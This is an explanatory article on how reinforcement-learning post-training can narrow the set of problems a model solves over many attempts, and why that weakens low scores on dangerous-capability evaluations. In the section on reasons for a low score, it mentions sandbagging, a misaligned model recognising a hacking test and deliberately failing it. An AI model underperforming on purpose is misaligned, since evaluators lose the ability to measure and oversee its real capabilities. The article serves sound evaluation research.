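# How the narrowing effect of reinforcement learning bears on tests for dangerous AI capabilities

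## What a capability evaluation estimates and how reinforcement learning can mislead it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would help someone cause severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or producing a pathogen. Developers run these tests before releasing a model to help decide which safeguards it needs. Evaluators cannot watch an amateur try to build a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, so they use proxy tasks, which are safer tasks that a model with the dangerous ability should be able to do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists the common forms of these tests, including multiple-choice questions, open questions that a person marks, tasks that the model carries out as an agent with tools, and trials that measure how much better people do with the model's help. Evaluators then compare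 the scores with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer would have to add protections.

If a model writes a working exploit for a piece of software in such a test, it can write at least that exploit. A failure is weaker evidence about what the model can do, because a different prompt, better tools, more attempts or further training might have produced a success. For this reason Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, treat evaluation results as lower bounds on what a model can do. Their example is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. In the first published test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. A later effort called Project Naptime gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a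 model use tools and act on the results. The model then exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several, so the original 5%, though correct for its set-up, greatly underestimated what the model could do.

Elicitation, the work that separates 5% from 71%, is an evaluator's effort to bring out a model's full performance through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance the evaluator measured and what a stated actor could obtain from the same model. The gap depends on the actor because a student with a chat account and an intelligence agency with stolen weights (the numbers that make up the model) can get very different results. Elicitation also has no obvious stopping point, since, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges, there will always be some further way to improve a model's score.

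### What reinforcement learning changes

Pretraining a language model on a huge body of text produces the base model, which has had no training to follow instructions, refuse or reason for reward. All later training is called post-training. It includes supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A checkpoint is a version of the model saved during training, and the released model is usually one of the last checkpoints. Some developers also keep a helpful-only model, which they train to follow instructions without training it to refuse harmful requests.

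At any checkpoint, the model builds its output one piece at a time, drawing each piece at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield a correct program on one attempt and a broken one on the next. The policy is the resulting probability distribution over whole outputs for a given prompt. For a task with right and wrong answers, an evaluator mostly cares about p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds under the policy.

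This p depends on the set-up as well as the weights. When Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested a small code-writing model, the best temperature for a single attempt was 0.2. For 100 attempts it was 0.8. (Temperature is a setting that controls how often the model picks unlikely pieces of text.)

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, changes p directly. A program checks each answer, for instance by comparing it with a known solution or running software tests on it, and training reinforces the correct ones. GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, samples a group of answers to one problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, none scores above the average, so the problem contributes nothing to that round of training.

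On hard problems, often no answer in a group is correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used groups of eight answers to compare RLVR algorithms. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, about 92% of groups that size will contain no correct answer. Training therefore seldom reinforces the rare solution, yet training on easier problems keeps changing the weights that produce it. Those changes might help, or they might move probability towards habits that work on the easy problems and away from the unusual approach that the hard one needs.

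### Measuring success over many attempts

To see that kind of loss, an evaluator has to look past the first attempt. The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts at a task succeeds. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which gives, for one task:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Chen and colleagues give three real programming tasks on which Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model, had single-attempt success rates of 90%, 17% and 0.5%. With ten attempts, the formula puts the chance of at least one success at almost 100% for the easiest task, 84% for the middle one and 5% for the hardest. With a hundred attempts, the chance for the hardest task rises to 39%.

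In practice nobody knows p. The evaluator draws n attempts, with n at least as large as k, counts the c successes, and computes:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts, chosen from the n, that contain no success. Chen and colleagues proved that this estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment is the true value. Putting c/n into the first formula in place of p gives an estimate that is too low on average. For example, with one success in 200 attempts and k = 100, the unbiased estimator gives 50% and the substitution gives 39%. With no successes, both give zero for every k, whatever the true p.

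*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the estimator assumes independent attempts, each drawn separately from the model's output distribution. An agent that carries notes from one attempt into the next breaks that assumption.

Evaluators usually average pass@k over a set of tasks. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) calls this average coverage, meaning the share of tasks a model solves within k attempts. On a single task, each extra attempt cuts the chance of total failure by the same factor, so that chance falls exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this problem by problem for a family of small models on 128 mathematics problems. Average pass@k over the same problems improved far more slowly, with its negative logarithm shrinking roughly as a power law, in proportion to k^(−b)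 for some constant b.

The mix of tasks explains the difference. After a hundred attempts the model has solved nearly all the easy tasks, and further progress depends on those where p, the chance of success on one attempt, is tiny. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the power law appears exactly when the distribution of p across tasks follows a power law near zero, with density proportional to p^(b − 1). Average success on one attempt reflects mostly the easier tasks, while coverage at many attempts depends on how many tasks have p close to zero and how close it is, so an evaluator cannot substitute the first measure for the second.

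In an invented example, a model solves an easy task on 30% of attempts and a hard one on 1% before reinforcement learning. After training, it solves the easy task on 70% of attempts and the hard one on 0.01%.

| Attempts per task | Easy, before | Hard, before | Mean, before | Easy, after | Hard, after | Mean, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 70% | 0.01% | 35% |
| 10 | 97% | 10% | 53% | ~100% | 0.1% | 50% |
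| 100 | ~100% | 63% | 82% | ~100% | 1% | 50% |
| 10,000 | ~100% | ~100% | ~100% | ~100% | 63% | 82% |

An evaluator who allows one attempt per task would find that reinforcement learning more than doubled the model's mean success rate, from 15.5% to 35%. But with a hundred attempts per task, mean pass@100 fell from about 82% to about 50%. The two pass@k curves cross at eight attempts. Putting the mean success rates into the single-task formula would miss both the decline and the crossing, because both rates give a pass@100 of almost 100%.

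The fall in coverage at many attempts is called coverage narrowing, and it often accompanies a rise in single-attempt accuracy, as it does here. If the model before training was the base model, the hard task is a boundary task, meaning one that the base model solves rarely but often enough for repeated sampling to find a solution. An evaluator who gives the trained model 100 attempts at this task has about a 1% chance of seeing any success. The trained model would need about 10,000 attempts to match the chance that the earlier model had with 100.

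If the easy task is a school exercise and the hard one is a step in a cyberattack, the headline score rises while the evidence of danger almost disappears. The arithmetic shows only that this can happen, but Yue and colleagues found the same crossing pattern in real models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

### Three reasons for a low score

A model may score badly because it lacks the ability, because it has the ability but declines to use it, or because it has the ability and tries every time but rarely samples a solution that works.

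A model can fail a task today without lacking the ability to do it. Chen and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if someone can get it to do the task by prompting, by fine-tuning on much less data than pretraining used, or by another technique that draws out latent abilities without adding new ones. This line is hard to draw in practice, but some cases look fairly clear. Brown and colleagues gave the Pythia models, a family of small open models, 10,000 attempts at each problem in a set of competitive programming tasks, and none of the models solved any of them. They think this is probably because the Pythia models saw less code in training than the other models in the study.

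It is easier to recognise that a model is declining a task when it refuses openly. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that refusals tended to lower scores on some of its biological and chemical weapons tests, so it took several of the scores from an earlier helpful-only version. A model might also underperform on purpose without saying so, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a misaligned system might recognise a test for hacking ability and deliberately fail it.

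A model that can do a task but rarely samples a correct solution fails without refusing, and without any intent to deceive. The evaluator sees a cooperative model repeatedly getting the task wrong, just as a model without the ability would. Removing the refusal training doesn't fix this. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) uses a made-up case of ten tasks with four attempts each to separate lost ability from lost reliability. A model that solves six tasks every time and the other four never has lost some ability. A model that solves nine tasks on some attempts, but none on all four, can still do the work and has become unreliable. Four attempts are enough to tell these two apart, but far too few when p is one in ten thousand.

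The description "has the ability but rarely samples it" can be stretched to cover anything. Brown and colleagues note that with unlimited samples, any model that gives every possible text some probability will eventually solve every problem. Random typing would too, so the claim needs to specify a sampling budget. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes this approach and sorts tasks by success probability into negligible, uncertain and feasible ranges. On that view, lacking an ability and rarely sampling it differ by degree.

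For a safety test, it matters a great deal whether someone could raise p with the resources they are willing to use. A success rate of 0.01% is useless to someone who types one question into a chatbot. It may be useful to someone who can run thousands of attempts and check them automatically, and perhaps more useful to someone who holds the weights and can train the model further. Evaluators do not yet have an inexpensive way to find out how easily p could be raised. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists methods for inferring "rare or suppressed" capabilities as an open research problem, and judges that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a harmful capability.

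### What developers rest on these scores

Developers nevertheless treat low scores as nearly ruling out a capability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. In the part of a safety case called an inability argument, developers argue that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm in question. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers at that time relied mainly on inability arguments.

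Some of these arguments no longer hold because models have become stronger. Anthropic now applies safeguards on the assumption that Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It still concludes that the model cannot replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons.

A capability evaluation gives a lower bound on what a model can do, but an inability argument needs an upper bound. The evaluation can support such an argument only if the evaluators tried to elicit the capability at least as hard, and as skilfully, as anyone who might misuse the model. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work for misuse in principle, though they think current evaluations fall well short of it. A handful of samples from a model just trained with RLVR is a particularly weak basis for claiming that level of effort, since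 an attacker could outdo the evaluators simply by sampling more.

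## Checking whether reinforcement learning has narrowed what a model can solve

Before deciding how much to trust a low score from a trained model, an evaluator can check whether reinforcement learning narrowed what the model can solve. This requires a version of the model from before the reinforcement learning. The evaluator gives both versions the same tasks and the same number of attempts at each, compares their pass@k curves over the whole range of k, and counts the tasks that the trained version gained and lost.

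### Running the comparison

To attribute a difference to reinforcement learning, the evaluator should compare two versions of a model that differ in nothing else. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained with GRPO directly after pretraining. For programming and visual reasoning, they started from models that had already had other post-training, because open-source developers had found reinforcement learning on a base model unstable and less effective for those tasks. These comparisons still isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but they don't measure any narrowing that happened earlier in post-training.

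Both versions had the same prompt, a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 16,384 tokens (the pieces in which a model writes text) per answer. Yue and colleagues left out the worked examples that evaluators often put in a base model's prompt, because the examples might change how the model reasons. Without them, the base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers, but they still solved hard problems when given enough attempts.

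At the same temperature, the trained model tends to give less varied answers than the base model, because reinforcement learning tends to lower a model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible outputs. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its coverage improved slightly but still fell short of the base model's. Reduced variety therefore explains only part of the narrowing they saw. An evaluator who skips this test can't tell whether raising the temperature would recover the lost solutions.

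The mathematics comparison covered Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta. On all six benchmarks, the trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts per problem.

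A more controlled experiment followed one model through training. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

At step 150 the trained model scores 0.8 points below the base model at 256 attempts, a difference of about seven problems. That is too small to be good evidence of narrowing, and three of the five other algorithms in the study ended slightly above the base model. By step 450 the gap has grown to 5.2 points, about 43 problems, while pass@1 has risen only a little further. Most of the narrowing came after most of the gain in reliability, so finding little narrowing in an early checkpoint is weak evidence about the model a developer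 finally releases.

An average score doesn't show how many problems a model gained or lost the ability to solve. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a competition for American school students, the 7B base model solved 23 and the trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In an excerpt of 51 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, another trained model lost four and gained one.

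These counts could be due to chance. If training had no overall effect on coverage, each task that changed status would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. Four changes would then all go in the same direction one time in eight, and five changes would split at least as unevenly as four to one three times in eight, so neither count is good evidence by itself. Yue and colleagues base their case on the same pattern recurring across many models and benchmarks, and on the steady decline in the table. A single suite of tasks would need at least six changes, all in the same direction, to bring the probability below 5%.

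Some turnover in which tasks get solved happens even when the model hasn't changed. Suppose a model solves a task once in 1,024 attempts on average. A batch of 1,024 attempts will contain no success about 37% of the time, and if the same model is given two batches, exactly one of them will contain a success about 47% of the time. An evaluator can measure this turnover by sampling the earlier version twice and comparing the results.

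The number of successes on a single task can be more informative than the number of tasks. With equal attempts and an unchanged success rate, each success is equally likely to come from either version. A result of three successes against none would then occur, in one direction or the other, about a quarter of the time. Ten against none would occur about once in 500 comparisons. (An evaluator who tests hundreds of tasks should still expect an occasional fluke of that size.)

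### How training can erase a rare solution

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) proposes an explanation for why a model might lose solutions that its training never punished. Zhou treats the base model's answers to a task as coming from two modes, a family of correct solutions sampled with probability w and a family of wrong ones sampled the rest of the time. If training could average the reward over every possible answer, it would raise w whenever w was above zero. In practice, each update uses only a small group of G answers, and the probability that none of them is correct is (1 − w)^G.

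With a success rate of 0.2% and groups of eight attempts, 98.4% of groups contain no success. Even at a success rate of 10%, 43% contain none. Those groups don't reinforce the rare solution, while updates from other tasks make the model favor whatever it already samples most. If that drift lowers the success rate from 0.2% to 0.02% before a success is sampled, the share of groups with a success falls from 1.6% to 0.16%, making training even less likely to recover the solution.

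The damage should therefore fall mainly on boundary tasks. Zhou defines these as tasks on which the base model succeeds in fewer than 10% of single attempts but has more than a 40% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, which implies a single-attempt success rate above about 0.2%. Easier tasks should suffer less because most groups of attempts contain a success to reinforce, and harder tasks because the base model has little coverage to lose.

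To test the prediction, Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B three times with GRPO on Omni-MATH. Average pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. Zhou then used one batch of base-model attempts to sort a separate set of 3,000 problems by difficulty, and another batch to measure coverage. With a single batch, some problems would count as boundary tasks because of a lucky success, and would look like losses when the luck did not repeat. On the boundary tasks, pass@256 fell by 39 percentage points.

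That would be strong support for the account, but the paper's numbers contradict each other. Zhou reports that the trained models lost an average of 654 boundary tasks that the base model had solved, but only 201 such tasks across all difficulty levels. The second count should include the first, so they cannot both be right. The results also can't serve as an independent replication of Yue and colleagues. The pass@1 and pass@256 figures for the base model and the first trained model match the earlier study's to the decimal on both benchmarks, although Zhou describes 1,000 updates with larger batches and the earlier figures come from a run's 150th step. All the evidence concerns one model family and two mathematics benchmarks, and Zhou did not track any rare solution across checkpoints to see whether it disappeared.

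Zhou also tested a remedy that changed only how training treated hard problems. When the base model failed all eight trial attempts at a training problem, the modified training ignored the reward and kept the model close to its original outputs. Pass@256 rose to 73.0%, above the base model, and the reported boundary losses fell from 654 to 91. This is a good way to test the mechanism, but the results come from the same set of counts.

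Other evidence on the mechanism is mixed. If all-wrong groups cause the narrowing, larger groups should help, and Yue and colleagues did find slightly better coverage at many attempts when they raised the group size from 8 to 32. But the model still ended below its base, and 94% of groups of 32 would miss a solution with a 0.2% success rate. They also stopped that run after 220 steps, and a shorter run may narrow coverage less regardless of group size. Results also conflict on whether a general penalty for drifting away from the starting model protects coverage. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, the penalty left pass@128 much lower, while a single run by Zhou with a stronger penalty ended with higher pass@256. An evaluator therefore can't safely infer from a training recipe whether the model kept its rare solutions.

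Zhou's arithmetic describes problems in the training set. Training never samples answers to a task outside that set, so any change in the success rate on it comes from what the model learned elsewhere. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, studied such side effects by comparing the strategies a model uses before and after training. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a newer Alibaba model, with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems. Then they gave both versions 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming, and sampled 16 responses per question from each. A language model described the strategy behind each response and grouped the responses that shared one, and another model checked the labels. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.38 to 0.78 for the drop.

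One programming question asked for the smallest difference between two numbers in a list whose positions are at least a given distance apart. Of the base model's 16 responses, eight used a binary search (which repeatedly halves a sorted list to find a value), six compared the pairs one by one, and two sorted the positions by value. After training, all 16 used the binary search.

About 13% of the trained model's responses followed a strategy that did not appear among the base model's 16 responses to the same question, but this does not show that training created the strategy. If the base model used a strategy in 5% of its responses, a sample of 16 would miss it 44% of the time. Finding no examples in 16 responses is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with the base model using the strategy in as many as 17% of its responses.

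The clearest single loss in the study came from a second training run, in which Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to the mathematics. In one test task, the model had to write a program that adds up the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts. One of its correct programs sorted the numbers first, which makes the sum quick to compute. The trained model failed all 1,024 attempts because every program it wrote ran out of time, and chance can't plausibly explain a change of that size.

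This was also not a boundary task in Zhou's sense, since the base model's success rate was 37%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training made the model more likely to use strategies that worked on the training problems, and that this tendency carried over to a task where those strategies failed. An evaluator who looked for narrowing only among tasks with very low initial success rates would have missed this case.

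### When coverage grows instead

Cheng and colleagues gave each version 1,024 attempts per task on six benchmarks. The table gives pass@1 and then pass@1024, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Base model | After mathematics | After mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 73.0 / 97.8 | 87.1 / 96.6 | 88.1 / 95.8 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 15.7 / 90.0 | 33.5 / 83.3 | 44.4 / 86.7 |
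| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 12.0 / 76.7 | 24.0 / 83.3 | 31.2 / 90.0 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7 / 63.1 | 25.8 / 63.7 | 31.6 / 60.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, multiple choice) | 36.7 / 100 | 46.0 / 97.5 | 45.4 / 98.5 |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8 / 34.0 | 9.9 / 51.0 | 11.2 / 67.0 |

Pass@1 rose in every row, but pass@1024 rose in some and fell in others. The largest change was on BoxNet, a set of box-moving puzzles, where training on mathematics alone raised coverage from 34% to 51%. On the same puzzles, Google's Gemma 3 12B, which had already been through instruction training, went from 16% to 30% coverage while its pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. It solved 14 new puzzles and lost none, a split that would occur by chance about once in 8,000 trials, but it became less reliable on the 16 it could already solve. On one puzzle it went from no successes in 1,024 attempts to 749. So pass@1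 and coverage can move in opposite directions.

Some of the smaller reversals in the table are less certain. On CodeContests, training on mathematics raised the number of solved tasks from 238 to 240 out of 377, while training on both mathematics and code lowered it to 228. The model trained on both lost 22 tasks and gained 12. Under the coin-toss test, a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time, so the reversal in the total may be noise, although the loss of the task with 375 successes is not.

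The AIME results need the same care. After mathematics training, the model could no longer solve two problems from the 2024 exam but could solve two more from the 2025 exam. Three of these four changes each depend on one to three successes in 1,024 attempts. The fourth, an increase from no successes to 24 on a geometry problem, is very probably real.

Cheng and colleagues also use a simplified model of training to prove when such losses and gains should occur. In it, a response consists of choosing a strategy and then executing it. Training shifts probability towards the strategies that work most widely on related training problems, while keeping the starting model's relative preferences among those strategies. To isolate the choice of strategy, they assume that the model being trained executes every working strategy perfectly and that training runs to its limit.

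Take N attempts per task and some share α of the tasks. Coverage falls by more than α/2 if two things hold:

- On at least a share α of the tasks, none of the strategies that training favours works.
- On no more than α/4 of the tasks is the starting model's success rate at or below ln(4/α)/N.

Coverage rises by more than α/4 under a different pair of conditions:

- On at least a share α of the tasks, the starting model's success rate is at most 1/(4N).
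- On no more than α/4 of the tasks is the trained model's success rate at or below ln(4/α)/N.

For 1,024 attempts and a share of 10%, the two thresholds are about 0.36% and 0.024%. In the case of loss, the starting model could solve almost every task within 1,024 attempts, and training then removed every working strategy from a tenth of the tasks. In the case of gain, the starting model had at most a 22% chance of solving each task in that tenth within 1,024 attempts, and training raised nearly all of those chances well above 22%. Both outcomes can happen without the model learning any new strategy, because training only has to change how often the model uses the ones it has.

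The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a benchmark can gain or lose coverage without meeting them, and real models do not execute strategies perfectly. Still, the conditions fit the broad pattern of the table, in which coverage grew most on BoxNet, where it started lowest. An evaluator can estimate the starting model's success rates by sampling, but cannot easily predict which strategies training will favour.

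A fair comparison between two agents that use tools has to give both the same number of attempts and the same limit on rounds of tool use per attempt. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) define PASS@(k,T) as the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may use up to T rounds of interaction with tools. They trained a model with GRPO on 200 questions that it had to answer by searching a small set of paragraphs, and tested it on 100 questions that each needed two searches in sequence. For example, the agent has to identify a film's director before it can look up the director's nationality.

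Given 64 attempts per question, each of up to five rounds, the trained agent solved 81 of the 100 questions and the starting model solved 77. With one attempt, the trained agent did slightly worse, scoring 33.5% against 36.3%. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning enlarged what the agent could do. But the trained agent solved only five questions that the starting model missed, and missed one that it solved, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 22% of the time. On 100 mathematics problems that were not used in the training, the same agent gained three and lost three, which gives some idea of how many problems are ordinarily gained and lost.

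A second set of 100 questions, whose two searches did not depend on each other, adds a little more support. The trained agent again gained five and lost one, and pooling the two sets lowers the probability of a split at least this uneven arising by chance to about 4%. But a variant that Zhai and colleagues trained with an extra reward for exploring gained four of the sequential questions and lost three. Together, these results suggest a small gain but do not establish one.

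The comparison also doesn't measure how far the trained model is from a true base model. The study's "base" was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through instruction training, so any solutions lost at that stage were missing from both sides of the comparison. The 64 attempts also can't show that the starting model was unable to solve the five new questions, because a model with a 1% success rate fails 64 times in a row more than half the time. Zhai and colleagues describe the mechanism as reweighting strategies that the starting model already had.

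When the same model was instead trained on the same 200 questions by supervised fine-tuning on expert answers, it solved only 73 of the sequential questions. The number of different search sequences it tried per question fell from about 40 to 15, whereas the version trained by reinforcement learning tried about 45. Other kinds of post-training may therefore need the same check.

### Whether success at many attempts is guesswork

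If a model produces hundreds of answers to a question, some may be correct despite faulty reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the correct one. The extra problems that base models solve at large k may therefore be lucky guesses, in which case failing to solve them after reinforcement learning would not indicate a loss of ability.

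Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue for this reading. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, is the same as pass@k except that an attempt succeeds only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (the reasoning written out before it) are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version of it trained by RLVR on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. The base model caught up under ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead under CoT-Pass@K at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

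The result did not hold on all their benchmarks. The difference was small on two easier sets of mathematics problems, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. An 8-billion-parameter model graded the reasoning in each answer several times, and the researchers checked some of its judgements by hand. They acknowledge that the grader makes mistakes.

Yue and colleagues had already checked for guesswork by reading the reasoning on the hardest problems that their models solved. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the base model gave at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model did so for five of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. They also removed the AIME problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, and the curves for the remaining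 18 looked much the same. These samples are small and come from a smaller model than the one Wen and colleagues tested, but they show that guesswork can't account for every rare success.

*Beyond Pass@k* approaches the problem through reliability. Its measure, Cover@τ, is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. If G(τ) stands for that share, then

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ

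Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all levels of reliability. At k = 1 the weights are equal, and the average is ordinary single-attempt accuracy. As k grows, nearly all the weight moves to reliability levels close to zero.

One set of probability problems had only 30 distinct correct answers, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts. On a harder version of the set, the same model's coverage was high for τ below 1% but dropped sharply by 2.5%, where some of the versions trained by reinforcement learning held up better. As in the tool-use study, the starting model had already received instruction training.

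The objection is serious wherever answers are short. It probably explains Cheng and colleagues' GPQA-Diamond result, in which a base model scored 36.7% with one attempt at each multiple-choice science question and 100% with 1,024. The model most likely just tried all the options. A safety evaluator who ran the same comparison on multiple-choice biology questions would risk mistaking the base model's lucky guesses for evidence of narrowing. Grading errors can also create false successes.

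This objection is much weaker for programming, because a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess, and Yue and colleagues found the same crossing curves there. An attacker also wouldn't care how good the reasoning behind a working exploit was. Whether the attacker can recognise a success matters more. Someone with a thousand different laboratory protocols and no way to tell which one is right gains far less from a rare success than someone who can test each exploit automatically.

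That difference suggests how to choose τ. An attacker who can make k attempts and reliably check each one has at least even odds of solving any task with a per-attempt success rate above roughly 0.7/k, so for a thousand attempts the relevant threshold is about 0.07%. A threshold of 20%, one of those that *Beyond Pass@k* reports, would exclude tasks that such an attacker could solve by trying repeatedly. It would be more sensible for a user who has to trust the first few answers.

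### Carrying the results over to dangerous tasks

None of these studies tested a dangerous capability. They used open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, usually trained on one or two kinds of problem, and their tasks had answers that a program could check. But they show that a model can improve at single attempts while losing solutions that it used to find, in one case more than a third of the time. The proposed mechanisms aren't specific to mathematics, so a developer has no good reason to assume that hacking or laboratory tasks are exempt.

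In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the effect of reinforcement learning on coverage depended on the starting model, the training data and the benchmark. On tasks outside the training domain, coverage rose in some cases and fell in others. Developers therefore can't correct a cyberattack score by adding the typical loss measured in mathematics.

Of these fields, programming is the closest to finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, since in both the result can be tested by running it. Training a model heavily on code may well strengthen some of the skills needed for an attack and weaken others. The retrieval study resembles weapons research less closely. Its agent searched ten paragraphs per question, two of which held the answer, whereas someone researching a pathogen would have to search a vast literature with no known answers to check against.

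Most of the tasks in these studies are also short, while a real attack can require many steps in a row. If an attack takes twenty steps and reinforcement learning raises the success rate at each step from 80% to 95%, the chance of completing the whole attack rises from about 1% to 36%. On long tasks, greater reliability at each step can therefore widen coverage even when the model gets many attempts, provided that training has not removed the only method that works for one of the steps.

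If post-training taught the model to refuse harmful requests, its refusals on dangerous tasks will look like lost solutions, a problem that doesn't arise in mathematics. The evaluator therefore has to separate refusals from failed attempts before counting losses. If the suite has only 20 tasks, the trained model would have to lose six and gain none for the count alone to be convincing, so it helps to compare success rates on each task as well. If the earlier version completes a step of an attack in 30 of 1,000 attempts and the trained version in none, the evaluator has strong evidence of a loss on that step, regardless of how the average success rate changed.

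## Choosing which version of the model to test

Comparing two versions of a model can show that training removed solutions, but an evaluator also has to decide which version's score to use as the measure of danger. A developer usually has four versions to choose from: the base model, a checkpoint saved partway through post-training, a helpful-only model and the release model.

| Version | What it can reveal | What it can hide | Main cost of a proper test |
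|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Solutions that post-training made rare | Skill at long tasks, which depends heavily on post-training | Special prompts and many attempts |
| Intermediate checkpoint | When a loss happened, and skills that later faded | Skills the model learned afterwards | Another full run of the tests for each checkpoint |
| Helpful-only model | Abilities that the release model refuses to use | Solutions that reinforcement learning made rare | Training and guarding a second model |
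| Release model | What users get | Whatever it refuses to do or rarely samples | Little beyond the test itself |

The choice depends partly on which weights an attacker could get. Someone with an ordinary account can use only the release model. A thief who copies the release model's weights can train the refusals away, so a helpful-only model is a reasonable stand-in for the result. Neither attacker has the base model. If the base model solves a task that the release model doesn't, this warns that further training might bring the solution back, but it doesn't prove that either attacker could do the task. If the developer publishes the base weights, as Alibaba did with Qwen2.5, anyone can sample from the base model, so its score is direct evidence of what an attacker could do.

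### The argument over testing base models

Researchers debated which version of a model to test on a public AI alignment forum, after a complaint that Google DeepMind tested the capabilities only of models already trained with reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback. This training rewards the responses that people, or a model standing in for them, prefer. The worry was that it can stop a model from showing a skill it still has.

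The complaint came with an analogy to a chess program whose trainers reward it for putting up a good fight and penalise it whenever it wins. Its measured rating would fall far below that of the version before this training, because it would generally find a way to lose. But to give opponents of every strength a close game, it would have to keep much of its chess knowledge, and it might even be stronger than any human. Testing the earlier version would reveal the strength the program had before this training, but not anything it learned while also learning to lose. The person who proposed the analogy had no remedy for that.

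Critics replied that developers don't train models this way for most of the skills that worry evaluators. Companies want models that write good software and work well as agents, so post-training rewards those skills. But they accepted the concern for tasks that look plainly harmful, such as weapons work and cybercrime, where a trained model might refuse or make little effort. The critics thought a small amount of fine-tuning would probably fix that.

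They also expected base models to do badly on long, open-ended tasks, even with careful prompting. As a precaution, they preferred to test a helpful-only model. The proponent of the analogy agreed that such a model would outscore the base model, possibly by a lot, but was uneasy about anyone training one. Training one does have a real drawback, since a helpful-only model is the version a thief would most like to steal.

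Another participant argued that the format of a test affects what a base model can do. Most chess games on the web are written in a standard notation, so a base model should play best when the prompt looks like a game record rather than a conversation. By the same reasoning, an evaluator could test programming by giving the base model the top of a source file, with a comment describing the missing function.

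### METR's comparison of GPT-4 versions

The critics' main evidence was an experiment published in 2024 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents. METR assembled 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming puzzles, server faults to repair, small web services to build, science questions to answer with a browser, and rough numerical estimates. Only two were hacking exercises, both from a "Very Easy" category. METR wanted tasks that were suitably difficult for the agents of the time and did not intend the set as a test of dangerous abilities.

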